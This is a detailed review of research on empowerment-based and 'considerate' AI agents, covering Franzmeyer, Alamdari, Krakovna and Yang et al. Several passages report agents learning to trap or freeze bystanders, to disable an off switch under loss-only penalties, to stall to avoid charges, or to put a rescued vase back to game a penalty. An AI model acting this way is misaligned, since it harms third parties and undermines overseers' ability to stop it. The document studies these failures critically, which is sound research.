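In all three environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that their agents performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate using the leader's reward, and sometimes better. They think their agents did better in tag because that reward is sparse. A helper trained on it learns something only when the adversaries catch the leader, whereas the amount of choice the leader has changes at every step and gives the helper constant feedback.

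If so, the result concerns ease of learning. With enough training, a helper that maximised the leader's true reward would earn the leader at least as much of that reward as any other helper. The tests suggest that choice was a good training signal for these tasks. Programmers often give agents hand-written intermediate rewards for the same purpose, but the tests didn't include a helper trained on one, such as the distance between the leader and the nearest adversary.

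All the leaders and adversaries were programs with fixed policies. The adversaries had learned to chase an unguarded leader and could not adapt once the guards arrived. The environments are also very small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are best read as an early demonstration that the objective can produce helpful behaviour at all.

### Whose choice counts

The objective includes only one leader's choice. In the tag game, several altruistic agents all serve the same leader. An appendix to the paper tests a single altruistic agent that serves two consumers at once, so the approach extends to more than one beneficiary. However, the general objective has no rule for combining the choices of several leaders, so a designer with two leaders has to add one.

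One extension would treat the two leaders as a single system and count the combined states they can reach. If the leaders move independently, this count is the product of their option counts, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum of bits. An altruistic agent that maximised this product would be indifferent between giving each leader four cells and giving one leader 16 while confining the other to one.

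The leader's choices have a weight of 1 and everyone else's, including the adversaries', have a weight of 0, so a guard loses nothing by pinning an adversary against the edge of the playing area. The guards gain from restricting an adversary only when that helps the leader. The hostile game character of Guckelsberger and colleagues gained directly from trapping the player, though the effect on the trapped agent may be the same in both cases.

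Giving the pursuers no weight is harmless in a game of tag, and counting everybody equally might well be worse. Suppose a guard can give the leader one more bit of empowerment by blocking three pursuers, each of whom loses one bit. The equal-weight sum falls by 2 bits, so an agent that maximised it would let the pursuers through. A designer who wants the agent to protect someone therefore has a reason to leave attackers out of the sum. But the altruistic agent has no concept of an attacker. It learns which movements reduce the leader's choice, and a nurse who has to hold the leader still, or a colleague who needs the same narrow passage, could reduce it too. An agent that gives the leader a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 would have the same reason to keep the nurse and the colleague away as it has to block an attacker.

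In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) make a related criticism of earlier research on goal-free assistance, including this paper. They say it either involved one assistant and one simulated user or treated the other people present as adversaries, and didn't measure how the assistant affected those people. They also say the 2021 helpers could move around but not change the layout of the environment. The switch that opens the door is a partial exception, but these helpers could wall anybody in only with their own bodies.

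### Reachable through somebody else

Yang and colleagues also criticise the discrete choice measure because it assumes that only the leader's actions influence which states the leader can reach. This assumption fails when a third party can move things around.

Imagine a person in a wheelchair whose controls are disconnected. A bystander pushes the chair to one of four rooms, picked at random. The person's discrete choice is 4 and their entropic choice is 2 bits, but their empowerment is 0 because they can't influence which room they reach. If an assistant connected the controls, the person could drive to only three of the rooms, since one doorway is too narrow to steer through. Their discrete choice would be 3, and if they were equally likely to pick each room, their entropic choice and effective empowerment would both be 1.58 bits. An assistant that maximised discrete or entropic choice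 would therefore leave the controls disconnected.

Conditioning on the altruistic agent's actions doesn't help here, because the bystander is the one pushing the chair. Conditioning on the bystander's actions too correctly brings entropic choice down to 0 for the disconnected chair, but the assistant must then model everyone present and track what each of them does. Immediate choice isn't affected by where the bystander pushes the chair, but if the person keeps trying all the dead controls, it counts every attempt as an option.

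Yang and colleagues nevertheless included discrete and entropic choice among the objectives they tested with a bystander present, adding discrete choice "for completeness". They changed the definitions slightly. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the leader's trained policy, whereas Yang and colleagues assume that the user acts at random and estimate the reachable states from samples. This assumption removes the hidden information about the goal. It also removes the incentive to keep the user undecided, because the estimate no longer depends on how confident the user is.

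Ellis and colleagues apply the original rationale to language models. They justify their coding assistant by arguing that empowerment quickly brings people to states where they have many choices, but their method never estimates how many programs the programmer could still write.

### What a purely altruistic agent lacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that increasing someone's choice is a proxy for helping them and isn't guaranteed to increase the reward they actually get. They give the blocked dead end as an example of the proxy failing, which they remedied by choosing a long enough horizon and a high enough discount factor. In a gridworld, a researcher can see that the leader fails to reach its apple and change the settings, but an assistant that doesn't know the goal can't check for failure this way, and its designer may not be able to either.

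They present the objective as a complement to ordinary reinforcement learning, not as a deployed agent's only goal. Adding it would push an agent with its own task to behave more considerately. The designer then has to balance help against the task. If the leader's choice has too little weight, the agent never makes the detour to the switch, and if it has too much, the agent stays on the switch and doesn't do its own task.

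## Agents with their own task that are charged for others' lost options

The altruistic agent of Franzmeyer and colleagues has no task besides helping others. Most machines have a task of their own, and its effects on other people are *side effects*, changes that the agent's reward doesn't account for, such as a vase broken on the shortest route across a room. One way to discourage side effects is to lower the agent's reward when it destroys options. Earlier methods of this kind mostly counted the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) counts what other people will still be able to do once the agent has finished.

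### The agent's reward and everyone else's

The agent works alone until it reaches a final state, and then other people use whatever it has left behind, like students who share a kitchen. It doesn't know exactly who will come or what they will want. Instead it has a list $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. $V(s')$ is the total reward that somebody can expect to collect if the agent stops in state $s'$. The agent maximises

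$$r(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{while it is working,}\\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{when } s' \text{ is final.}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for its own task. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects weigh. At $\alpha_2=0$ it ignores everyone else. $F$ is the aggregation rule, and Alamdari and colleagues try three:

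- expected value, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$
- worst case, the lowest $V(s')$ among all value functions with a probability above zero
- losses only, $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the state in which the agent started

A fourth version gives each person $i$ a separate coefficient $\alpha_i$ and adds up the weighted expected values.

The entries in $\mathcal{V}$ can stand for different people, for different things one person might want, or for a mixture. The expected-value rule therefore uses $P(V)$ as a weight, so somebody who rarely uses the kitchen counts for little even if the agent could cause them serious trouble. The worst-case rule protects a visitor who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up as much as a daily user.

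### What the agents did

In a simulated kitchen, Alamdari and colleagues set both coefficients of the expected-value rule to 1 and compared it with two alternatives. One was an agent with no extra term. The other used the same formula but judged the next cook's prospects by how well the agent itself could do that cook's task. In each pair below, the first number is the agent's extra steps and the second is the next cook's, relative to what each would need in the original kitchen if they ignored everyone else.

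| Agent | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra term | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Judges by its own abilities | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Judges by the next cook's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, both agents with an extra term close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In the peanut case, the next cook has an allergy. An agent that judges by its own abilities cleans the kitchen in one step, which would be enough for itself, but the next cook still can't work there. It also puts the salt on a top shelf that it can reach easily but the next cook can't. In the cookie case, both agents preheat the oven, which saves the next cook two steps. So the expected-value rule rewards agents for helping as well as for avoiding harm.

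How much the agent helps depends on $\alpha_2$. In *Be Considerate*, the earlier version of the paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tested two agents that work at the same time and share the only key to a factory. In this test, the caring agent receives a share of the other agent's reward at every step instead of a final reward.

| $\alpha_2$ | Caring agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
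|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key at any coefficient above 1/90. Above 1, it also lets the other agent go first, which transfers 8 points to that agent without changing the total. When the agents work in turn, a high coefficient can reduce the total, because the first agent loses 12 points hauling extra wood to the factory and the second gains less than that from it.

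### A key that one, several or no colleagues can use

Suppose an agent has finished with the only key to a storeroom, and one of five colleagues, each equally likely, will need it next. The agent can keep the key, so that no colleague can use it; leave it in Ada's locker, which only she can open; leave it in the workshop, which everyone except Eve can enter; or leave it in the hall, which all five can enter. Each step out of its way lowers the agent's score by 1, and a colleague's value is 1 if they can get the key and 0 otherwise. The last four columns give the agent's total score.

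| Place | Extra steps | Colleagues who can use it | Expected value, $\alpha_2=10$ | Expected value, $\alpha_2=40$ | Worst case, $\alpha_2=10$ | Worst case, $\alpha_2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Ada's locker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Workshop | 6 | 4 | **2** | 26 | −6 | −6 |
| Hall | 12 | 5 | −2 | **28** | −2 | **8** |

Under the expected-value rule, the agent keeps the key if $\alpha_2$ is below 5, uses the locker up to about 8.3 and the workshop up to 30, and goes to the hall only above that. Eve is the last to get access because the agent has to walk six more steps for her alone. Her share also shrinks as the group grows, so with 100 colleagues, of whom only Eve can't enter the workshop, the agent would go to the hall only if $\alpha_2$ exceeded 600.

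Under the worst-case rule, the agent never chooses the locker or the workshop, because Eve's value is 0 in both. It goes to the hall if $\alpha_2$ is above 12 and otherwise keeps the key. When $\alpha_2$ is 10, the rule meant to protect Eve leaves all five colleagues without a key, whereas the expected-value rule leaves out only Eve.

With separate coefficients of 2 for each of the other four, the agent would choose the hall if Eve's coefficient were above 6. Under the losses-only rule, if the key hung in the workshop at the start, the agent would never take it to the hall, however high $\alpha_2$ was, because Eve had no access to lose.

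Alamdari and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the key to a mail room. They replaced the value functions with a list of skills (such as collecting a package) and the states in which each skill can begin. When all the skills are equally likely, the extra reward is proportional to the number of skills people can still use, so this variant is the closest to counting options. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, the agent left the key where two of the five others could reach it. With $\alpha_2 = 5$, it chose a place that four could reach, and with $\alpha_2 = 25$, it took the key to the common area, which was open to all five.

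### Who pays for whom

A third experiment directly compares the rules using six agents that enter a room one at a time, each from its own door, to play with a doll. The first agent chooses where to leave the doll, with $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=10$. Without the extra term, it takes the doll with it. Under the expected-value rule, it leaves the doll close to the majority, and under the worst-case rule, it leaves it where the distance to the farthest agent is smallest. Under the losses-only rule, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would put the sixth agent at a disadvantage. This rule ignores gains to the other agents, so the result is a mild form of gridlock.

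Counting only losses prevents the agent from offsetting one person's loss with another's gain, provided each person has their own value function. If a single function represents a whole group, a gain to one member can still cancel a loss to another.

Separate coefficients shift losses between people in a different way. Three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner, Alice, loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the acting agent tramples the flowers, and with 1 it walks around them. With 10 it gives up 50 to build a fence, which also forces Bob, the third agent, to take the long way. The fence saves Alice 20, so it becomes worthwhile once her coefficient is somewhat above 2.5, with the exact threshold depending on how many steps Bob loses. Here too the units act as a weight. If Alice reported a loss of 200 for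 the same flowers, a coefficient of 1 would be enough for the agent to build the fence. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales and that coefficients to correct for this are hard to find.

The 2021 version also includes a fairness rule in which the agent maximises the lowest *weighted* value, $\min_i \alpha_i V_i$. This works as intended when values are negative, as they are when every step has a negative reward. When values are positive, a higher coefficient raises a person's weighted value, so the rule is less likely to protect them. A coefficient of 0 for any person would then fix the minimum at 0, leaving the agent no reason to consider anyone.

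All of these rules subtract a penalty for harm, and the agent will still do the harm if its task is worth more than the penalty. In the building with four people, suppose the agent earns 1 for opening the new wing and loses $\alpha_2$ for each bit that anybody loses. Plan 1, which locks the fourth person in, causes a loss of 3 bits, and plan 2 causes a loss of 0.19. With $\alpha_2=1$, the agent rejects plan 1 and carries out plan 2. With $\alpha_2$ above about 5.2, it rejects both. With $\alpha_2$ below one-third, it would carry out plan 1 if there were no less harmful way to open the wing.

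Designers often set the weight on this penalty by trial and error. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, choose the highest weight at which the agent still completes its task. That seems reasonable when the side effect is a broken vase. But in the building, if plan 1 were the only way to open the wing, the same procedure would lower the weight until the agent locked the fourth person in.

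An agent can also avoid the charge by never finishing, since the extra term applies only in a final state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen under the expected-value rule if every step has a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted and the agent has some way of finishing for certain. The negative rewards from endless delay then outweigh any charge. If waiting brings no negative reward, the proof doesn't apply, and an agent that expects a large charge may have a reason to stall.

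### Harm compared with what?

A loss is measured against a reference point, which this literature calls a *baseline*. The expected-value and worst-case rules have no baseline, because they score only the state the agent leaves behind. The losses-only rule uses the starting state, but another option is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. These two baselines are the same if nothing else changes while the agent works, but they can differ greatly when other people are active.

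Krakovna and colleagues studied this problem for agents that preserve their own options. Their agent earns a bonus for being able to complete a random future task, defined as reaching a goal state $g_i$. If that would take $N_i(s)$ steps from state $s$, the task contributes $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ to the bonus. An agent with this bonus tends to leave vases intact because some future task may need them. It also has a reason to stop other people from using things up.

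Krakovna and colleagues define an *interference incentive* as any case where the bonus alone, without a task, gives the agent a reason to depart from its default behaviour. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. No future task can involve the dish once the customer has eaten it, so the agent takes it off the belt. The incentive is strong even in a model with only two states, "uneaten" and "eaten", where the dish can change only from the first to the second. The agent gains by interfering unless tasks that require the eaten state are at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely as tasks that require the uneaten state, which is 100 times at $\gamma=0.99$.

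Their remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the default, such as doing nothing, and has reached state $s'$. A future task now counts only to the extent that both agents could complete it:

$$V_i(s,s')=\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}=\min\big(V_i(s),V_i(s')\big).$$

The second equality holds when outcomes are certain, and it gives the losses-only rule with inaction as the baseline instead of the starting state. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent gains nothing by saving it. The agent interfered once per episode without the inaction baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it.

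The same problem should arise when the options belong to other people. Suppose Ben is about to book the last meeting room, which would leave Ada without one. An agent penalized only for losses since the starting state would stop him if it could, because the penalty includes Ada's loss but not Ben's gain. Under the expected-value rule, Ben's gain might outweigh her loss. With an inaction baseline, the agent would let him book, since Ada would lose the room even if the agent did nothing. Alamdari and colleagues leave baselines other than the starting state to future work.

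Using inaction as the baseline also causes problems. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. With some penalties based on inaction, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step* can prevent this. But then an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop has no reason to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase, because once the agent is outside, the broken vase is part of the default outcome. The 2018 paper favours the step-by-step comparison, and the 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning.

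Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of harmlessness. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for any lesser damage. An agent penalized only for losses also has no reason to leave an off switch alone if disabling it keeps more states within reach. In the 2018 tests with an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for every change did not. But penalizing every change also discourages improvements.

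Krakovna and colleagues considered empowerment as the measure and found no version that avoided interference. Penalizing only decreases in empowerment misses some damage, because the number of reachable states can stay the same while the states change. If an assistant took away the eight rooms that somebody uses and opened eight others, that person would still have 3 bits of empowerment and the assistant would receive no penalty.

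### Rescue and later variants

A baseline of inaction gives the agent no credit for ending a misfortune it didn't cause. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested this with a person trapped in a vat, which the agent can smash. The agent's penalty for side effects compares each action with inaction at that step. With only its own task and this penalty, the agent rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes in the basic version, because smashing a vat is irreversible damage. Adding a term for the change in the other person's prospects, including gains, raised the rate to 99.8%. When no one was trapped, the agent with both terms left 99.2% of the vats standing.

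Tong and colleagues estimate the other person's prospects with value functions that the agent learned from its own experience, so it doesn't need to know anyone's reward. They present this as an advantage over Alamdari and colleagues' method. The approach works in their grid because the agent can fall into a vat too and learn how being trapped affects its own prospects. But in the peanut kitchen, the agent that judged others by its own abilities missed the allergy. Tong and colleagues' experiments also include only one other person at a time, so they don't test any rule for combining several people's prospects.

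*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests two answers to that question. One is to give higher coefficients to whoever has the lowest expected return, which is the rank-based weighting described earlier. The other is to let the members of a group vote. The paper reports no new experiments with either.

Two papers change how the agent weighs the penalty against its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that the system adjusts as it runs, which gives a formal guarantee limiting the overall rate of violations. This guarantee would not by itself stop all the violations from falling on the same person. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) replaces the weight with a strict order of priority. The agent must first satisfy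 a constraint that protects the people in its care, and it pursues its own objective only among the actions that remain. In the building example, a constraint against locking anyone in would rule out plan 1 however much reward the agent got for opening the wing.

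## An assistant that serves one person beside a bystander

Alamdari and colleagues included other people in the agent's reward. An assistant that belongs to one person usually doesn't. It maximises its user's empowerment, and anyone else nearby is a *bystander*, who shares the environment but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) described how this can disempower the bystander in a short conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. Their example was caregiving, where a robot that helps a patient also works near relatives and other carers. Their longer paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, followed in November 2025. A 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a formal definition, a theorem and experiments on 400 computer-generated layouts.

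### Four hand-made grids

The 2025 experiments take place in Disempower-Grid, a collection of small gridworlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls, and boxes that the two people can't move. Each person earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, whatever the other person does. The researchers first trained the user and the bystander alongside an assistant that acted at random, so that neither policy would depend on a helpful or an obstructive assistant. They then froze both policies and trained the assistant, which never saw either person's goal.

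The experiments tested four objectives that concern only the user: effective empowerment, the variance proxy of Du and colleagues, discrete choice and entropic choice. The assistant had different abilities in each of four hand-made grids.

| Grid | What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around and push or pull a box next to it | The assistant pushed a box across the way out of a hallway and left it there |
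| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push, but not pull | Lost about as much empowerment, although the user gained less |
| Move Any | Move any box by one cell, without a body of its own | Lost empowerment because of where the boxes ended up |
| Move Any and Freeze | The same, and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant froze the bystander, more often as training went on |

The bystander lost a statistically significant amount of empowerment in every grid under every objective, so replacing empowerment with one of the simpler objectives does not prevent the loss.

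In the first grid, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander needs the hallway. The assistant pushes a box to its right, which helps the user and shuts the bystander in. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant's reward doesn't include the bystander, so both moves give the same reward and the assistant never pulls the box back.

With pulling disabled in this grid, the assistant helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much, perhaps partly because it could no longer undo a bad push. Yang and colleagues warn that restricting an assistant may prevent side effects only by preventing useful help.

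In the last grid, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander even though it was rewarded only for the user's empowerment. More freezing went with more empowerment for the user and less for the bystander. Freezing probably helps the user because a bystander who walks about gets in the way and makes the results of the user's moves less certain. Salge and Polani's robot had the same reason to avoid unpredictable people, but this assistant could stop the person instead.

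To check that the hallway result didn't depend on one arrangement, the researchers made 110 variants of the first grid by moving a key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, a goal in the hallway prevented the assistant from pushing the box there. The bystander lost empowerment even when the two people had different goals. Harris and simonsdsuo's maze gave a similar result for agents with independent rewards. However, all 110 variants have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are good evidence about this one hallway but little evidence of how common such hallways are.

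### Comparing two assistants

The revision defines disempowerment as a difference between two assistants in the same environment. Let $E_i(s;\pi_A)$ be the effective empowerment of person $i$ in state $s$ over the next few steps, when the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$. Over a whole episode, that person's total is

$$J_i(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_i(S_t;\pi_A)\Big].$$

The assistant maximises $J_U$, the user's total. The *disempowerment* of the bystander is

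$$D_B(\pi_A,\pi_{\text{ref}})=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant. A positive $D_B$ means that the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than they would have had with the reference one. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* argues that this definition detects losses that measures of reachable states miss. For example, the occupant of the wheelchair with disconnected controls could end up in any of four rooms but had no influence over which.

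Taken literally, though, the definition doesn't suit a scripted bystander, because it computes effective empowerment under the bystander's actual policy. A program that always takes the same shortest path has an effective empowerment of 0 with any assistant, so $D_B$ would be 0 even if the assistant walled the program in. The experiments avoid this by replacing the script with random actions when they estimate empowerment. The published rates therefore describe what a bystander could influence by acting randomly, and the script only determines which positions the bystander reaches.

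### When many small trade-offs add up

The theorem in the revision gives a condition under which $D_B$ must be positive. It starts from a single action $a$ of the assistant in state $s$. Let $Q_i(s,a;\pi_A)$ be the empowerment that person $i$ can expect, now and later, if the assistant takes that action and then follows its learned policy. Let $\bar Q_i(s;\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be what the person can expect from the same state if the reference assistant acts throughout. The user's gain and the bystander's loss are then

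$$g_U(s,a)=Q_U(s,a;\pi_A)-\bar Q_U(s;\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \ell_B(s,a)=\bar Q_B(s;\pi_{\text{ref}})-Q_B(s,a;\pi_A).$$

An action is a *local trade-off action* if the user's gain satisfies $g_U\ge\delta_U>0$ and the bystander's loss satisfies $\ell_B\ge\delta_B>0$. Pushing the box into the hallway is an example.

Next, $\eta$ measures how much more often the learned assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would in the same states:

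$$\eta=\sum_s d(s)\,\big[\pi_A(\mathcal H(s)\mid s)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal H(s)\mid s)\big]_+.$$

$\mathcal H(s)$ is the set of trade-off actions available in $s$, $d(s)$ is the discounted number of visits the learned assistant makes to $s$, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. Finally, $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ is an upper limit on whatever the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does. The theorem then states that

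$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\text{out}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_B(\pi_A,\pi_{\text{ref}})>0.$$

For example, suppose each trade-off action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, and the learned assistant performs six more of these actions than the reference assistant would. The extra actions remove at least 3 bits. If the learned assistant's other actions restore no more than 2 bits, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than they would have had with the reference assistant.

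The user's gain $\delta_U$ doesn't appear in the inequality, so an assistant that harmed the bystander this often without benefiting anyone would also satisfy it. But the gain is why training on the user's empowerment would push an assistant towards these actions. This is likely to happen where the assistant can open or close a passage, such as the hallway.

Most of the difficulty lies in $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$. An assistant might begin by opening a gate that lets the bystander into a large hall, which the reference assistant would seldom have done. In the hall, it might then repeatedly do less for the bystander than the reference assistant would do *from there*. Each of those later steps looks like a loss, although the bystander may be better off overall. For the conclusion to follow, $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ has to include the full value of getting into the hall. So the theorem is mainly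 a way of accounting for a harm once the assistant has learned its policy. A designer with only a floor plan and an objective can't use it to predict whether the bystander will lose, because $\eta$ depends on what the assistant learns.

### The 400 generated layouts

The revision's larger experiment replaces the hand-made grids with 400 generated five-by-five layouts. It compares an assistant trained on the user's empowerment with a "goal inference" assistant, which helps the user reach a particular goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

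| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander could lose influence in several ways. The assistant might block a passage with a box or, if it has a body, by standing in it. It might narrow the space around the bystander, leaving only some routes open. It might leave the bystander trapped behind boxes that it had no reason to move. In the last condition, it could also freeze the bystander.

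#### Why goal inference did worse

Despite its name, the goal inference assistant could observe the user's goal, so the harm it did to bystanders didn't come from wrong guesses. In single-user tests by Du and colleagues, an assistant that knew a short, correct list of goals was faster than one that maximised empowerment. Here, knowing the goal was associated with more harm to the bystander.

A plausible explanation is that an assistant with a known goal needs only one clear path. Suppose it has to move a box out of the user's way and can put it either in an unused corner or in a side passage that the bystander needs. If the user's goal lies elsewhere, both places are equally good to an assistant that knows the goal. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment may prefer the corner because the user might want to use the passage, and this also keeps the passage open for the bystander.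 If the user could reach nine cells with the passage open and six with it closed, putting the box in the corner gives the user $\log_2(9/6)\approx0.58$ more bits of empowerment.

Freezing makes the difference larger. A bystander who wanders onto the user's path delays the user, and a goal inference assistant loses nothing by freezing the bystander somewhere off the path. An assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment also has a reason not to freeze the bystander, who would then be an obstacle that stays in place for four steps. This protection is accidental, however, and in the hand-made grid of the 2025 paper the reasons for freezing were stronger, so the assistant learned to freeze the bystander from the empowerment objective alone. The protection also covers only space that adds to the user's options, which excludes the bystander's own locked office or a ramp that only the bystander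 needs.

#### What the random reference does to the rates

The figure in the empowerment column falls from 56% to 27% as the assistant gains abilities. Yang and colleagues conclude that greater capability need not increase disempowerment and that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant may help the user with less harm to others. This is possible because an assistant that can move any box from a distance never has to stand in a doorway and has more places to put a box.

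But the reference assistant has the same abilities as the trained one and uses them at random. Suppose one in ten of its actions freezes the bystander for four steps. The bystander is then frozen about a third of the time ($1-0.9^4\approx34\%$), and an assistant that froze them a fifth of the time would count as an improvement. The rates could therefore fall from one row to the next because the reference got worse. Comparing the two columns avoids this problem because both assistants are measured against the same reference in each row. The gap between 27% and 96% is the strongest result in the table, and the downward trend in the first column is much weaker evidence.

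Comparing the trained assistant with a random one also affects what counts as harm. If a bystander starts out behind a box and the trained assistant leaves the box alone, it has taken nothing away compared with an assistant that does nothing. But a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so against that baseline the trained assistant appears to disempower the bystander. Krakovna and colleagues showed that a badly chosen baseline can give an agent bad incentives. Disempower-Grid uses the baseline only for measurement, not in the assistant's reward, so it can't distort what the assistant does, but it can change how many layouts count as harmful. Reporting the rates against an inactive assistant as well would separate harm from a failure to help.

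The definition also counts any positive difference, however small. Without a threshold or a significance test, sampling noise would cause an assistant with no real effect on the bystander to be classified as disempowering in about half of the layouts. The rates measure only how often bystanders lost empowerment, and it would also be useful to know how much they lost.

#### A user who always starts trapped

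Every generated layout starts with a trapped user, so the assistant always has a reason to move boxes. Du and colleagues tested similar situations because that is where a person most needs help. These layouts are a sensible place to look for side effects, but the rates are conditional on the user starting out trapped. They don't estimate how often an assistant would harm a bystander in an ordinary home or office, where nobody is stuck for much of the day and the assistant may do best to do nothing. Yang and colleagues said that disempowerment in their hand-made grids requires a bottleneck, and that a trapped user gives the strongest contrast but isn't strictly necessary.

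The simulated people don't adapt either. The bystander follows a fixed policy and never learns to avoid the assistant, stand in a doorway to keep it open, or complain. The researchers chose this to establish that the effect occurs in the simplest case. Real people might reduce the harm by asking for the box back. They might also give up on a passage that the assistant often blocks, and a measure based on what they could do would not reflect that they had stopped trying.

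There is little evidence from outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents large-scale evidence from real conversations that AI assistants can disempower their users, but it leaves the question of how users might disempower *other* users through an AI to future work.

### Looking three steps ahead

The revision estimates empowerment over three steps. In an open five-by-five grid, a person in a corner can reach 10 of the 25 cells in three steps, and getting to the opposite corner takes eight. If a bystander is at the closed end of a hallway and the exit is four steps away, their score is the same whether or not a box blocks the exit. The box lowers the score only once they move closer to the exit. The totals $J_U$ and $J_B$ add up the scores over the whole episode, so they can reflect the blocked exit later, but only if the bystander's script takes them towards it. The proof in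 *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that links effective empowerment to reward requires a long horizon, so it gives little reason to expect three-step empowerment to track how well either person does.

The estimate also varies only a person's first action and lets everyone else act at random, whereas the definition uses the full sequence of actions and the assistant's learned policy. If the assistant moves at random during the estimate, the result reflects where it has already put the boxes, but not that it would put a box back every time the bystander got past, so the estimate would understate how much such an assistant restricts the bystander.

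A long corridor shows how much the first of these changes matters. A person in it can step left, step right or stay. With three deliberate steps, they can reach seven cells, which is 2.81 bits. If only the first step is deliberate and the next two are random, the first step carries about 0.33 bits of information about where they end up, because the random steps obscure its effect. The next case adds a box directly to the person's right.

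| What varies | Corridor clear | Box beside the person | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 2.81 bits | 2 bits | 29% |
| The first step, then two random ones | 0.33 bits | 0.09 bits | 73% |

The one-step estimate mostly reflects a person's immediate surroundings. It should be good at detecting a box pushed up against the bystander, but it is less suited to detecting a rearrangement that leaves the bystander room to move but cuts them off from half the building. Since the assistant is trained with the same kind of estimate for the user, the assistant has a stronger incentive to clear the cells around the user than to open a distant door.

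### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in what the assistant maximises. The 2025 paper tested the equal-weight sum of the two people's empowerment, *joint empowerment*, which it credits to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, although that paper used the name for the capacity of the whole team. At each step the assistant receives

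$$E_U(s)+E_B(s),$$

with each term estimated as if the person acted at random. The researchers expected this not to solve the problem. They tested it on the 106 variants of the hallway grid in which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander.

It worked better than they expected. They report that the assistant learned to increase the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and had no significant effect on it in the other 48%. The bystander's reward was significantly higher, and the user's significantly lower, than with the assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment (p < 0.001 for both).

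In the appendix, the figures are the reverse of those in the main text. The bystander's empowerment increased in 51 layouts (48%), and the assistant still disempowered the bystander in 55 (52%). Either way, the layouts split roughly in half. In the layouts with an increase, the bystander had 2.08% more empowerment than with a random assistant. In the others, the bystander had 0.59% less, which was not a significant difference. Before testing each group, the researchers sorted the layouts by whether the bystander had gained, so the significant gain in the first group isn't surprising. The comparison across all 106 layouts is more informative, and it showed that the bystander had significantly more empowerment under the sum than under the user's empowerment alone.

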